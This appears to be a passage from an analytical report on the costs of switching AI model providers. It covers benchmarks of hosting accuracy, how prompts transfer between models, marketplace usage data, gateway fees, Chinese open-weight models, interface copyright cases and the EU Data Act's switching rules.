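Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how Moonshot then extended the benchmark to look for other faults. Many reports of poor scores turned out to involve wrong values for the decoding settings, which control how the server picks each token from the model's probabilities. Moonshot now enforces fixed values for two of these settings when Kimi K2 is reasoning.

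Reduced numerical precision, or quantization, is another cause. Hosts can save memory and money by storing a model's parameters with fewer digits, like rounding 0.1337 to 0.13. The errors are tiny but can build up over a long answer. Faults in the KV cache, where a server keeps intermediate results for tokens it has already processed, can have a similar effect. Short tests can hide both problems, so Moonshot's benchmark includes AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that requires long answers. A host's stated precision doesn't guarantee its accuracy either, since He and colleagues found sharp differences in accuracy between hosts that advertised the same precision.

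Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests, so it has a reason to find fault with them. But most of its tests are public, and the vLLM case shows that the faults can be real. The full benchmark takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so a host can run it more easily than a small customer can.

The Open Responses suite would not reliably catch such faults. Even the broken vLLM setup produced 218 valid tool calls, so a server like it could pass the suite's single function-call test. Customers would learn more from a behavioural benchmark published by each model's developer, but only open-weight models have competing hosts to compare.

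### The same prompt with a different model

A customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic changes models as well as providers. Most tests of how well prompts work after a change of model use optimised prompts. Software produces these by trying many wordings and examples on one model and keeping the best. Optimised prompts probably fit their original model more closely than handwritten ones do, so the results may overstate how much performance prompts usually lose in a move.

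Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, optimised prompts for solving chess puzzles and moved them, unchanged, to other models. They used 559 puzzles for optimisation and another 559 for testing. They tried the prompts from each of seven models on seven others, which gave 49 combinations. Compared with a one-sentence instruction to find the best move, accuracy rose in 31 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

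One prompt, optimised for Jev 1.13, raised the scores of all seven other models by 0.18 to 3.10 points. Jev 1.13 is a weak player that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text. With this prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of the puzzles, more than with any prompt optimised for it. The prompt optimised for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the other seven. A prompt's performance on the old model is therefore a poor guide to its performance on the new one.

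The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. With the plain instruction, the eight models solved between 6% and 32% of the puzzles, while the best optimised prompt added less than eight points to any model's average. A model with a low price per token could still cost more to use. Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor cost $0.20 per million output tokens but wrote about 8,200 tokens per move, so a thousand moves cost $1.68. That was ten times as much as with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which wrote 14 tokens per move.

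Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in an appendix to *Surrogate Fidelity*, a paper on a different subject. They optimised a prompt for each of 11 models to judge whether one statement follows from another, then tried each prompt on the other ten models. Across 400 questions, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% relative to the original prompt.

Despite that small average, nearly one answer in ten changed. The models gave the same answer as before to 90.4% of the questions on average. A company that sorted complaints this way might see little change in overall accuracy while about a tenth of its complaints went to a different department.

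Both studies compare a borrowed prompt with a plain one. A customer deciding how much work to put into a move needs to compare the old prompt with one adapted to the new model. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) reports scores that allow this comparison for questions about images. Prompts optimised for three other models averaged between 71.5% and 73.1% on Qwen3.5-4B, while a prompt optimised for that model by the same method reached 75.0%. The borrowed prompts, used unchanged, therefore scored about two to three and a half points lower. They still beat a prompt that a rival method had optimised for Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 70.3%.

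The loss was greater in *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), which used sets of prompts to make a model's creative writing more varied. The small model Qwen3-1.7B gained only 64–67% as much variety from two other models' prompts as from its own. In *APO-DD* (2026), where models had to separate intertwined conversations, some prompts that improved Qwen3.5-9B's performance made Gemma-4-12B perform worse than it did with the unoptimised prompt.

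Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, examined what makes a prompt portable. They began with a 1,749-character worked example that showed models how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. For each of six open-weight models, their software kept deleting parts of the example as long as the model's output stayed the same. On average, it removed 65% of the text.

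The study then tested each shortened example on the other five models. With output randomness set to zero, 22 of the 30 combinations produced usable output, and those 22 averaged 78% accuracy. Counting the other eight as zero lowers the average to 57%. The most severely shortened examples worked worst on other models. Llama-3.3-70B needed only about 29 tokens, too few for most other models, while the 90 tokens that Gemma-2-9B needed gave 97% accuracy on other models. A company that expects to change models might therefore keep some explanation in its prompts that its current model doesn't need. However, the study used only one example and one task.

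These results agree with earlier work. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues that named the problem "Model Drifting", and another study in which the best prompt templates did not carry over even between models in the same family. It also cites research in which formatting changes that preserved meaning moved models by as many as eight places in a ranking. A gateway that rearranges a prompt could conceivably have a similar effect, although none of these studies tested one.

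Most of the models in these tests were small or cheap, and none was among the strongest of late 2026. Stronger models may work better with prompts written for another model. For now, the best estimate is that moving a prompt unchanged usually lowers accuracy by a few points and occasionally causes a severe failure, and that customers can only tell which will happen by testing the prompt on the new model.

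### Changing models during a conversation

A customer who moves a live service may also have conversations in progress. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues tested what happens when one model continues a conversation that another began (*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, 2026). They used nine models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In each test, one model gave all the answers except the last, and a second model gave the last. They compared that answer with the one the second model gave when it had also given all the earlier ones.

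One set of 200 conversations tested whether models could follow a growing list of requirements, such as format, length and required words. The switch changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 points, depending on the pair. The effect was statistically significant in 18 of the 72 pairs, compared with about four expected by chance. In another set, with questions about a passage of text, the effect was significant in 16 of the 72 pairs but never much larger than four points.

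The second model seems to imitate the first one's behavior. GPT-5-nano scored 13 points higher when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been following the instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored nearly eight points lower after GPT-5-nano. Even when the whole passage was available, models sometimes stuck to an earlier answer instead of checking it against the text.

Customers can avoid this problem by moving only new conversations to the new model. If they can't, Khraishi and colleagues suggest replaying old conversations through it beforehand, which requires customers to have kept them. Their tests covered only plain text and a single final answer, so they don't show what happens when an agent loses its hidden reasoning or has to continue another model's tool calls.

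*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) comes closer to that case by measuring how agents with stored state behaved under pressure after a change of model. Compliance started at 94–97% and shifted by 3.3 points between GLM and Gemma and by 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek, with no significant change for the remaining pair. But an agent can comply with its instructions and still fail to finish a task, such as a bug fix that takes fifty steps.

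### What testing a new model costs

In the earlier hypothetical example, adapting and testing the prompts cost more than rewriting the interface code. Ding's results suggest that a company using only text and its own tools could avoid much of that rewriting with a translator. Testing costs are harder to avoid, for simple statistical reasons.

Suppose the company runs the same test cases on its old and new models. Let d be the smallest fall in accuracy that it wants to detect, and q the share of cases in which exactly one of the two models is right. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real fall, it needs roughly this many cases:

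n = 7.84 × q / d²

If q is 10%, the company needs about 870 cases to detect a three-point fall and 4,000 to detect a fall of 1.4 points. Each case produces two answers. If a member of staff takes two minutes to judge each answer, 870 cases take 58 hours and 4,000 take 267 hours. A common request format would not reduce that work.

The cost is much lower if a program can check the answers, as it can for arithmetic or code with tests. A company could also use another model to mark them, but bias in that model is a serious risk. In simulations by He and colleagues, a marker that consistently overrated a weak host let through far more bad answers as its bias grew, and checks against known correct answers reduced the harm. A company that already has good test cases with answers it trusts has covered much of the cost of its next move.

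None of these tests measured everything involved in a move. They didn't transfer a provider's stored files or memory, replace its hosted tools, or record how many hours engineers spent. None of them moved the same application twice, once with a common format and once without, which would be the most direct way to find out how much the format matters.

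## What usage data and users' reports show about switching

Controlled tests show what can go wrong when companies switch, but not how often they do. Much of the earlier evidence on switching rates came from surveys, some by investors with a stake in the answers, such as Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Usage records are better evidence, though the available ones cover only parts of the market.

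### Several models, but mostly one

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied records from Microsoft's Azure cloud that show how much each business customer used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. They also studied data from the public pages of the OpenRouter marketplace. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

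Multi-homing means using several providers or models at the same time. On Azure, the share of companies that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% two years later. But in June 2025, most of these companies put over 90% of their usage on a single model, while a substantial minority gave a second model at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most were experimenting. For example, a company might run its support agent on one model and send a few hundred trial requests a month to another.

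The Azure figures count models rather than providers, and OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time. A company that sent hard questions to GPT-4o and easy ones to the smaller GPT-4o mini would count as multi-homing, although both models came from OpenAI. A company that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude through Amazon would count as using only one model. The share of companies that use rival developers' models could therefore be higher or lower than 50%. Some companies use many models, such as Airbnb, which uses 13 according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

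The Azure result is also provisional. In 2026 three of the four researchers, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, published a version titled *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Its abstract describes only OpenRouter data and does not mention multi-homing.

### Why much cheaper models did not take over

On OpenRouter, open-weight models typically cost 87% less than closed models with the same score on a combined index of eight benchmarks, or about 39 cents per million input tokens instead of $3. Yet closed models kept most of the usage. A chart by Demirer and colleagues shows the open-weight share rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December, although their introduction says it stayed below 30%.

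The gap has at least two possible explanations. The cheap models may be worse in ways that the benchmarks don't measure, so that customers are right to pay more. Or customers may avoid them for reasons other than the quality of their answers, such as a weaker brand, doubts about privacy or poorer support. Lock-in could add to either, since a company that has carefully adapted its prompts to Claude would have to adapt and test them again if it switched.

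The request format explains very little of this gap, because OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing only the model's name. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of the same marketplace, describes the same puzzle in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a programming benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Claude was still more popular in the coding tools Cline and Roo Code. Fradkin suggests that Claude might have been better in ways the benchmark did not measure, that its brand might have helped, or that the tools might have worked better with it.

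Customers responded only moderately to price even when switching required no change of format or model. Demirer and colleagues estimate that, among hosts of the same open-weight model, a 1% price cut was associated with about 1.1% more tokens. Some of that response came from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a host automatically. The estimate covers short-run changes. Hosts of the same model can also differ in speed and accuracy, so a customer may have good reasons to ignore a small saving.

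Popular models still changed quickly. The ten leading models of December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage, and none had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. But a new leader can emerge without taking customers from an old one. In August, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 free in Roo Code and gained a huge share within a week, while usage of the other top models continued on its earlier trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one and took hardly any usage from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Anthropic's customers may have been locked in, or they may have preferred Claude.

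### Customers who chose to be able to switch

A newer study, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter over a longer period, from February 2024 to October 2026, to measure how fast models lose value. The typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer models from other developers took roughly four fifths of the lost share.

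A model's share can fall even if its customers stay, so these declines don't prove that the market has almost no lock-in. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year. Among models still on sale at the end of that year, the median earned only 8% less than after launch. Much of the loss in share could therefore have come from new work going to new models while old work stayed on the old ones.

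Zhang and colleagues also examined model usage within 277 applications and found that older models lost share there almost as fast as on the whole platform. A new leading model typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of arriving. This is stronger evidence of switching, but it has a similar weakness because the applications were growing too. Many coding tools also let users pick a model from a menu, so a change in a tool's mix of models may reflect thousands of individual choices that required no engineering.

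Part of the analysis estimates how attached customers were to a developer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that customers who leave a Claude model are no more likely to choose another Claude model than its general popularity would suggest, and a score near 1 means that almost all of them stay with Anthropic. The estimate was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.39. This suggests that attachment was fairly weak where every developer's models were available through the same interface, and some of it was probably simple preference.

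Even among these customers, half of the eventual shift took about five and a half weeks after a better alternative appeared. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to the work of testing a new model on the customer's own tasks and adapting the application. They did not measure the causes, but rewriting for a new request format cannot have been a large part of the delay.

The speed of switching also depended on the type of work. In programming, a leading model lost half its share in nine weeks. In role-play this took about seven months, and in translation there was no measurable decline during the first year. A translation service may gain too little from a stronger model to justify even a small effort or expense in switching, whereas a coding agent that fails less often can quickly make up for it.

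These results all come from an unusual group of customers. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to be able to switch, and its customers don't include large companies with negotiated contracts. Zhang and colleagues describe their estimates as the rates at which models lose value "among buyers who can leave". They expect large companies that have tested and approved a particular setup to move more slowly, but have no data on these companies.

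This selection makes OpenRouter a poor guide to how often companies in general change provider, but more useful as a rough upper limit on how much switching a common format could produce. Its customers already have one interface, and they probably had more to gain from switching than companies that never signed up. Prompts, approvals and contracts would still slow down a bank that adopted the same format.

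### How to tell lock-in from preference

Better data could distinguish lock-in from preference. A company that is locked in should keep its old applications with its current provider but build new ones, which require no rewriting, with a cheaper or better rival. If it prefers the current provider's models, it should choose them for new applications too. Researchers would need to follow the same company across several providers and know when each application began. The Azure records cover only one seller, and OpenRouter's public pages do not identify most customers.

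Model retirements offer another way to test whether customers are locked in. Zhang and colleagues found a median service life of 16 months across 141 dated model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. When a provider shuts down a model, its customers have to test a replacement whether they stay or leave, so switching providers takes less extra work than at other times. A burst of departures at these times would suggest that the difficulty of switching had been holding customers back. If nearly all of them chose the same provider's next model, preference would be a better explanation, although stored data and contracts could still keep some of them.

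An experiment could measure the effect of the format itself. A large provider or gateway could offer a random half of its customers a ready-made translation into a rival's format, then compare how much work each half moved over the next year. If the customers also shared their own test scores, researchers could see whether the ones who stayed were getting better answers.

### What broke when an agent changed models

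Users' reports give more detail about what switching involves. In Mozilla.ai's *Open Models are ready for agents. Their APIs are not*, a developer describes building Octonous, an agent that runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The developer says that when such an agent moves from Claude to a strong open-weight model at a host that advertises compatibility with OpenAI, basic chat works at the first attempt, but problems appear afterwards.

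| What the agent relied on | What happened after the move | What a common format could do |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming of tool calls | The user interface received fragments of JSON it could not read | Fix the problem, if hosts follow the format |
| Web search | No search was available, so the agent answered from old training data without sources | Agree on the request; somebody must still run the search |
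| File uploads | The host had nowhere to keep a file | Agree on the request; the host must still store files |
| Code execution | The host could not run the code that the model wrote | Agree on the request; somebody must still provide a safe place to run code |
| Shortening of long conversations | The developers had to write their own method | Agree on the request, as Open Responses now does; the host must still do the work |
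| Prompt caching | The agent's own caching arrangements stopped working | Agree on the settings; the host's software decides what it can reuse |
| Usage figures | The agent could no longer tell users what a task had cost | Require hosts to report the figures |

A format could fix the streaming and much of the usage reporting. The other five problems require a host, a gateway or the customer to build and run something. A single request can also run into more than one of them. For example, the agent can't analyse a user's spreadsheet, because the host can neither store the file nor run the code that would read it.

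Mozilla.ai sells a gateway, Otari, as a remedy for the gap, so it has an interest in describing the gap as large. The article gives no test results or hours of work, and its evidence doesn't fully support its claim that the models themselves are no longer the obstacle. But its list is specific, and a developer could check each item against a host's documentation in an afternoon. Hosts may have added some of these services since the article was published.

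Argonne National Laboratory, an American government research centre, had trouble mainly with formats. Its gateway, Argo-Proxy, gives researchers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at one address. Ding, who developed both the gateway and LLM-Rosetta, the translation software it now uses, reports that the earlier version relied on handwritten translation code. That code supported only Chat Completions and could not handle the changes when Anthropic revised its format and OpenAI introduced Responses. The new version replaced about 2,000 lines of that code with LLM-Rosetta and went through 13 trial releases.

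Two thousand lines is a modest amount of code, and one small team maintained it for everybody at the laboratory. But the work was continual, and each new format added to it. The switching condition counts rewriting the interface only once, whereas an organisation that wants to keep several providers available has to keep updating it. Argonne also moved much of this work rather than eliminating it, since LLM-Rosetta contains about 23,000 lines that somebody has to update. A common format would help an organisation like Argonne more than a company that switches providers once and stays.

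### What gateways charge and what customers come to rely on

OpenRouter charges the provider's price per token plus a fee. According to Demirer and colleagues, in 2025 the fee was 5.5% when customers bought credit from OpenRouter. For customers who used their own account with a provider, the fee was 5% of what the same request would have cost on OpenRouter.

A company that bought $100,000 of usage a month would pay $5,500 in fees. After 20 months, its fees would equal the $110,000 that a common format saved on the one-off cost of changing the interface in the earlier hypothetical example. A start-up that spends $500 a month would pay $27.50, far less than the cost of maintaining a second connection. A large company might prefer to run open-source gateway software itself, which avoids the percentage fee but takes staff time.

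Many customers evidently find OpenRouter's fee acceptable. Zhang and colleagues count about 12 billion tokens a week on OpenRouter in early 2024, and its weekly traffic had reached 164 trillion by October 2026. Customers who use it only to reach models can leave fairly easily and save the fee by going directly to a provider, which limits what OpenRouter can charge.

A company becomes more dependent on a gateway that does more than pass requests along. Otari, for example, can run web searches and code, store uploaded files, and stop a user who has spent too much. A company that uses all these features can change models more easily because the search tool and the files stay in place, but leaving Otari becomes harder than leaving a gateway that only translates requests. The company can protect itself by running the open-source version on its own machines, but it must then maintain the search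 and storage, and secure the code that its agents run.

### State on the provider's servers

The identifier of a stored conversation does not work at a new provider, even if both providers accept the same format. For example, a driver might send an insurer's claims agent photographs of a damaged car and a description of the accident, and the agent might save a note that the other driver disputes the story. If the insurer changes provider before the driver asks for news, it has to download the conversation and photographs, send them to the new provider, and replace the old identifiers in its own records. It can copy the agent's note if the old provider lets customers export such notes, but the new provider's model cannot use the old model's encrypted reasoning. Losing cached work matters least, because the new provider can redo it for the normal price of the input.

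The insurer could avoid most of this by keeping the conversation, files and notes in its own database and sending what the model needs each time. Letting the provider store them is attractive because the customer has less code to write and less data to send. None of the usage studies shows how many companies do this, so the share of the market with this problem is unknown.

Some large companies have promised to make part of an agent's information easier to move. In December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Notion, a maker of workplace software, signed a letter from Interoperable Context, an initiative to let customers share information among AI tools. The companies commit to supporting common standards for instructions, skills, documents and knowledge bases. An engineering team could then give a new coding agent the same written instructions as the old one, and a support team could run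 several agents from one knowledge base.

The letter leaves out much of what the insurer would need. It says there can be good reasons to keep "conversation histories, memories, personalization, and other internal states" private to one agent or platform. Privacy is a good reason not to pass a driver's conversation to other companies automatically, but a weaker reason to deny the insurer a usable copy of its own records. The letter neither promises such a copy nor rules it out.

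The companies have mostly offered to share things that customers already write and keep themselves. That is still useful, because a team may have spent months on its instructions. But the letter sets no deadline. Neither Anthropic nor Google had joined by 7 December, although the letter relies partly on standards that Anthropic created, including MCP and Agent Skills.

### Moving to Chinese open-weight models, and away again

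The price gap in 2026 was large enough for some companies to move despite these obstacles. In July, a million output tokens cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable model, $15 with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and about $0.87 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Fortune (2026). If DeepSeek could do the same job with a similar number of tokens, a company that generated a billion output tokens a month would save about $49,000 a month by moving from Fable. It could then recover the $360,000 switching cost from the earlier example in a little over seven months.

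Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said the company had halved its AI spending by steering employees towards Kimi and another Chinese model family, GLM. DoorDash, a food delivery company, uses Kimi for what its technology chief calls "lower-level work". Complete switches seem rarer, but the start-up Lindy dropped Anthropic's tools altogether for DeepSeek's models, according to another article in Fortune (2026). These examples show that companies can switch, but they are weak evidence of how many do, because executives like to announce savings and seldom announce abandoned migrations.

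Two committees of the US House of Representatives saw the same trend as a threat. Their joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November, compares Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Smalley (2026) writes in The Record that removing the models would likewise take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

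In the report's foreword, "years" refers to the earlier pattern with equipment like Huawei's. The foreword says replacing AI models "can take months of work". The two chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, so they had little reason to understate the difficulty.

DoorDash gave the committees a more detailed estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news summary of the report. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing for each. It said that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had an interest in sounding flexible, and it was making a forecast, not describing a completed move. The range is still plausible, because an engineer who uses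 Kimi to draft code can pick another model the same day, while replacing a model inside an ordering system may require new prompts, new tests and changes to the surrounding software.

Customised models are harder to replace. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including one that summarises about 250,000 cases and calls a day. To replace that model, Airbnb would probably have to train another on its own examples and check the summaries again, even if both models used the same request format.

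The chairmen's worry about future terms has some basis. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, newer Chinese licences require some big commercial customers to negotiate their own terms with the developer, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. But Airbnb runs its Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or maintained a commercial agreement with one. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it without the developer's servers, which a customer of Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra cannot do. New restrictions would mainly affect that company's access to later versions.

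Finding the models may take longer than replacing them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it, rename it and put it inside another product. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the model. A company that used Cursor could have depended on a Chinese model without knowing it.

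## The right to copy an interface and the duty to let customers leave

Customers can change provider more easily if rivals are allowed to copy the format their programs already use, and if the old provider has to hand over what it has stored for them. Copyright and contract law largely decide whether rivals may copy a format. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers leave, but lawyers disagree about how much of the model API market it covers.

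### What the Supreme Court decided in Google v. Oracle

Oracle owns the copyright in Java SE, a platform of ready-made code for programs in the Java language. To find the larger of two numbers, a programmer types a short command such as `Math.max(4, 6)`. According to the US Copyright Office's *Google LLC v. Oracle Am., Inc*, that command relies on two kinds of code: declaring code, which names each task and places it in the platform's organisation, and implementing code, which carries the task out. In a model API, the field names and their nesting resemble declaring code, while the model and its servers carry out the request, as implementing code does.

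After buying Android in 2005, Google wrote its own implementing code for smartphones but copied about 11,500 lines of Java's declaring code so that programmers could keep using the commands they knew. Oracle sued, and a jury accepted Google's defence of fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, held that copyright protected the lines and overturned the jury's finding, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc*. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 for Google.

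Courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair, and the Court found that all four favoured Google, according to the law firm CLL. The nature of the work favoured Google because declaring code is mainly functional. The purpose did too, because Google was building what the Court considered a new and "transformative" platform, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc* (2021). Google also copied little, about 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in the Java API, and took only what programmers needed.

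On the remaining factor, market harm, the Court reasoned that Android was not a substitute for Java and that Oracle was poorly prepared to enter the smartphone business. Shearman & Sterling's *Supreme Court Finds Copying Of Computer Code A Fair Use* adds that Oracle stood to gain from a larger pool of Java programmers. The Court also worried that enforcing the copyright would harm the public by discouraging creative work.

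Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Justice Alito. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, they argued that Google's copying was overwhelmingly commercial, destroyed Oracle's market and took the part of Oracle's code that attracted programmers to Android.

The Court never decided whether copyright protects interfaces. It assumed for the sake of argument that Oracle's code was copyrightable, which left the Federal Circuit's ruling on that point intact, according to Haug Partners' *The Supreme Court says that Google's use of Oracle's copyrighted software*. The Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) calls the decision formally narrow, since courts balance the fair use factors case by case. An American company that copies an interface therefore has a good defence but no guarantee of winning, and few small hosts could afford a decade of litigation as Google did.

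### The European answer in SAS v. World Programming

SAS Institute sells software for statistical analysis, and its customers write programs in the SAS language. A British company, World Programming (WPL), built a system that ran those programs, so customers could leave SAS without rewriting them. WPL's system is closer to a compatible model endpoint than Android was, because WPL competed directly for SAS's existing customers.

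In *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012), the Court of Justice of the EU held that copyright in a computer program does not cover its functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. The court reasoned that protecting functionality would allow companies to monopolise ideas, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog (2012). A European rival therefore usually doesn't need an exception like fair use. But the court said a language or file format might still qualify for ordinary copyright as a separate work if it was its author's own intellectual creation.

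According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the ruling also allows a licensed customer to study how a program behaves and build a competitor, as long as the customer does not copy the manuals. When the case returned to England, the High Court rejected SAS's claims about functions, programming language and file formats but found that WPL had copied too much of SAS's manual into its own.

### Copying a model provider's format

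Accepting requests with fields named `messages` and `tool_calls` looks fairly safe for a host in Europe. In the United States, copyright doesn't protect single words and short phrases, so a developer of a model API would have to claim copyright in the selection and arrangement of its fields. A host could answer that it copied far less than Google did, and only what customers' programs needed.

Two of Google's arguments would be weaker if the host made them. The host sells much the same service as the original provider, so its use of the format is less obviously transformative, and it may take customers directly from that provider. But model developers generally publish their formats and earn their money from the models, so a lost market for the format itself is hard to identify. Anthropic and Google would also be in an awkward position if they sued, since both run endpoints that copy OpenAI's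 format.

Documentation is riskier to copy than an interface. A host may explain in its own words that `tool_choice` controls whether the model must call a tool. If it pastes OpenAI's explanation into its own manual, it copies the kind of material that made WPL liable for copyright infringement.

Contracts can restrict copying where copyright does not. SAS also sued WPL in the United States and won about $79 million because WPL had breached its software licence and obtained it by fraud. A model provider's terms could likewise forbid customers to use its service to build a competing one. European law overrides contract terms that stop a lawful user from studying how a program works, but a host with American operations could not rely on that protection. Open Responses avoids much of this uncertainty because its open licence permits copying.

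### How a customer leaves under the EU Data Act

Permission to copy a format doesn't help a customer whose files and conversations remain with the old provider. The Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854) addresses that problem for "data processing services", roughly cloud services. It protects customers in the EU wherever the provider is based. It has no general exception for small providers, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, and it covers free trial services. Germany's regulator applies it to contracts that predate September 2025, according to Heuking's *"Data Processing Services" under the Data Act* (2026).

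Suppose the Act covers the provider of the insurer's claims agent described earlier, and the insurer gives notice on 1 March 2027. The contract may require at most two months' notice, so the move can begin by 1 May. The provider then has 30 days, until 31 May, to complete its part while keeping the service running and giving reasonable help. The insurer has at least 30 more days, until 30 June, to download anything it has missed.

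The provider can extend the 30-day transition to up to seven months if it promptly shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer may also choose a longer transition. A pay-as-you-go customer that stores nothing with the provider can just stop sending requests, so these deadlines mainly help companies with fixed-term contracts or stored data.

The European Commission (2026), in its answers to common questions about the Act, defines exportable data as the customer's input and output, along with metadata generated by the customer's use of the service. That covers the driver's photographs and the agent's replies, and probably the agent's saved notes. Encrypted reasoning is more doubtful, because providers may withhold data about their services' internal workings to protect trade secrets. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, they may do this only if withholding the data does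 not impede or delay the switch.

Customers can also take "digital assets" that they have a right to use independently of the old contract. These include applications, security settings and access rights. An insurer could take its tool code and configuration, but not Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What the new provider's service has to match

The technical duties depend on the kind of service. Providers of infrastructure as a service (rented machines and storage) must take reasonable steps to help the customer reach "functional equivalence" at the new provider, meaning that features common to both services give materially comparable results for the same input. They do not have to rebuild the customer's system there.

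Providers of finished applications and of platforms for running code have lighter duties. They must offer open interfaces and export data in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format. A model API would most likely fall into this category, which is sensible because no provider can promise that a rival's model will summarise a contract in a comparable way.

From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, including for moving the data out. Until then they may recover their own costs. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists costs that will remain, including engineers' time, double payments during the move, and features that the customer has to rebuild. When a customer uses two services in parallel, providers may still pass on the cost of moving data.

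Early termination penalties are also still allowed, although the law firm Deloitte Legal says they must be proportionate. Suppose a company agrees to spend $100,000 a month for a year and leaves after four months. A penalty of a quarter of the remaining $800,000 would be $200,000, more than the cost of rewriting the interface in the earlier hypothetical example. It is uncertain whether a regulator would accept that penalty as proportionate.

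Here is how the Act would affect the costs in that example:

| Cost of leaving | Effect of the Data Act |
|---|---|
| Rewriting interface code, $120,000 | Little, unless the EU adopts a common format |
| Adapting and testing prompts, $160,000 | None |
| Replacing stored conversations and hosted tools, $80,000 | The provider must export the data; the customer must still replace the tools |
| Provider's fee for the move | Falls to zero in January 2027 |
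| Penalty for ending a contract early | Still lawful if proportionate |

For customers of model APIs, the right to export their data matters more than the end of data transfer fees, particularly if they use agents whose history is stored on the provider's servers.

### Whether a model API is a data processing service

The Act covers services that let customers draw on a shared pool of computing resources on demand over a network. The resources must be configurable, scalable and elastic, and customers must be able to start using them quickly with little involvement from the provider.

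Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a model API sold to businesses is difficult to exclude from the Act. Customers sign up by themselves, pay by the token and increase their usage as needed, so in his view they are buying computing power. He considers Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock, which offer models through existing cloud platforms, even clearer cases. He thinks ordinary consumer chatbots are probably outside the Act. The Commission treats music streaming in a similar way, because listeners want the songs and not the computers that deliver them.

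Heuking, a German law firm, reads the law more narrowly. It argues that the law covers services that give customers access to computing resources, but not those that merely use such resources in the background. On this reading, the law would not cover a payroll program that runs on cloud servers, because its customer configures pay rules and never controls the servers.

Draft guidance from the ACM, the Dutch competition and consumer regulator, partly supports that view. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ACM thinks a service meets the definition only if customers want it precisely for its access to shared computing capacity. But the draft also advises interpreting an element of the definition broadly when it is doubtful whether a service meets it and the service meets all the others.

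Gauci's argument is strongest for companies that host open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, so the host mainly sells time on its processors. The narrower reading is more plausible for closed models, because a company that chooses Claude for its answers could not get them by renting the same amount of computing power elsewhere. But even a closed model's API is more like an ordinary cloud service when it also stores customers' files and runs code for them.

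The broad reading seems more likely to prevail for business APIs, because the Commission counts applications and services among computing resources. But the Commission does not mention AI models in its answers on switching, and those answers do not bind courts. The Court of Justice would make the final decision.

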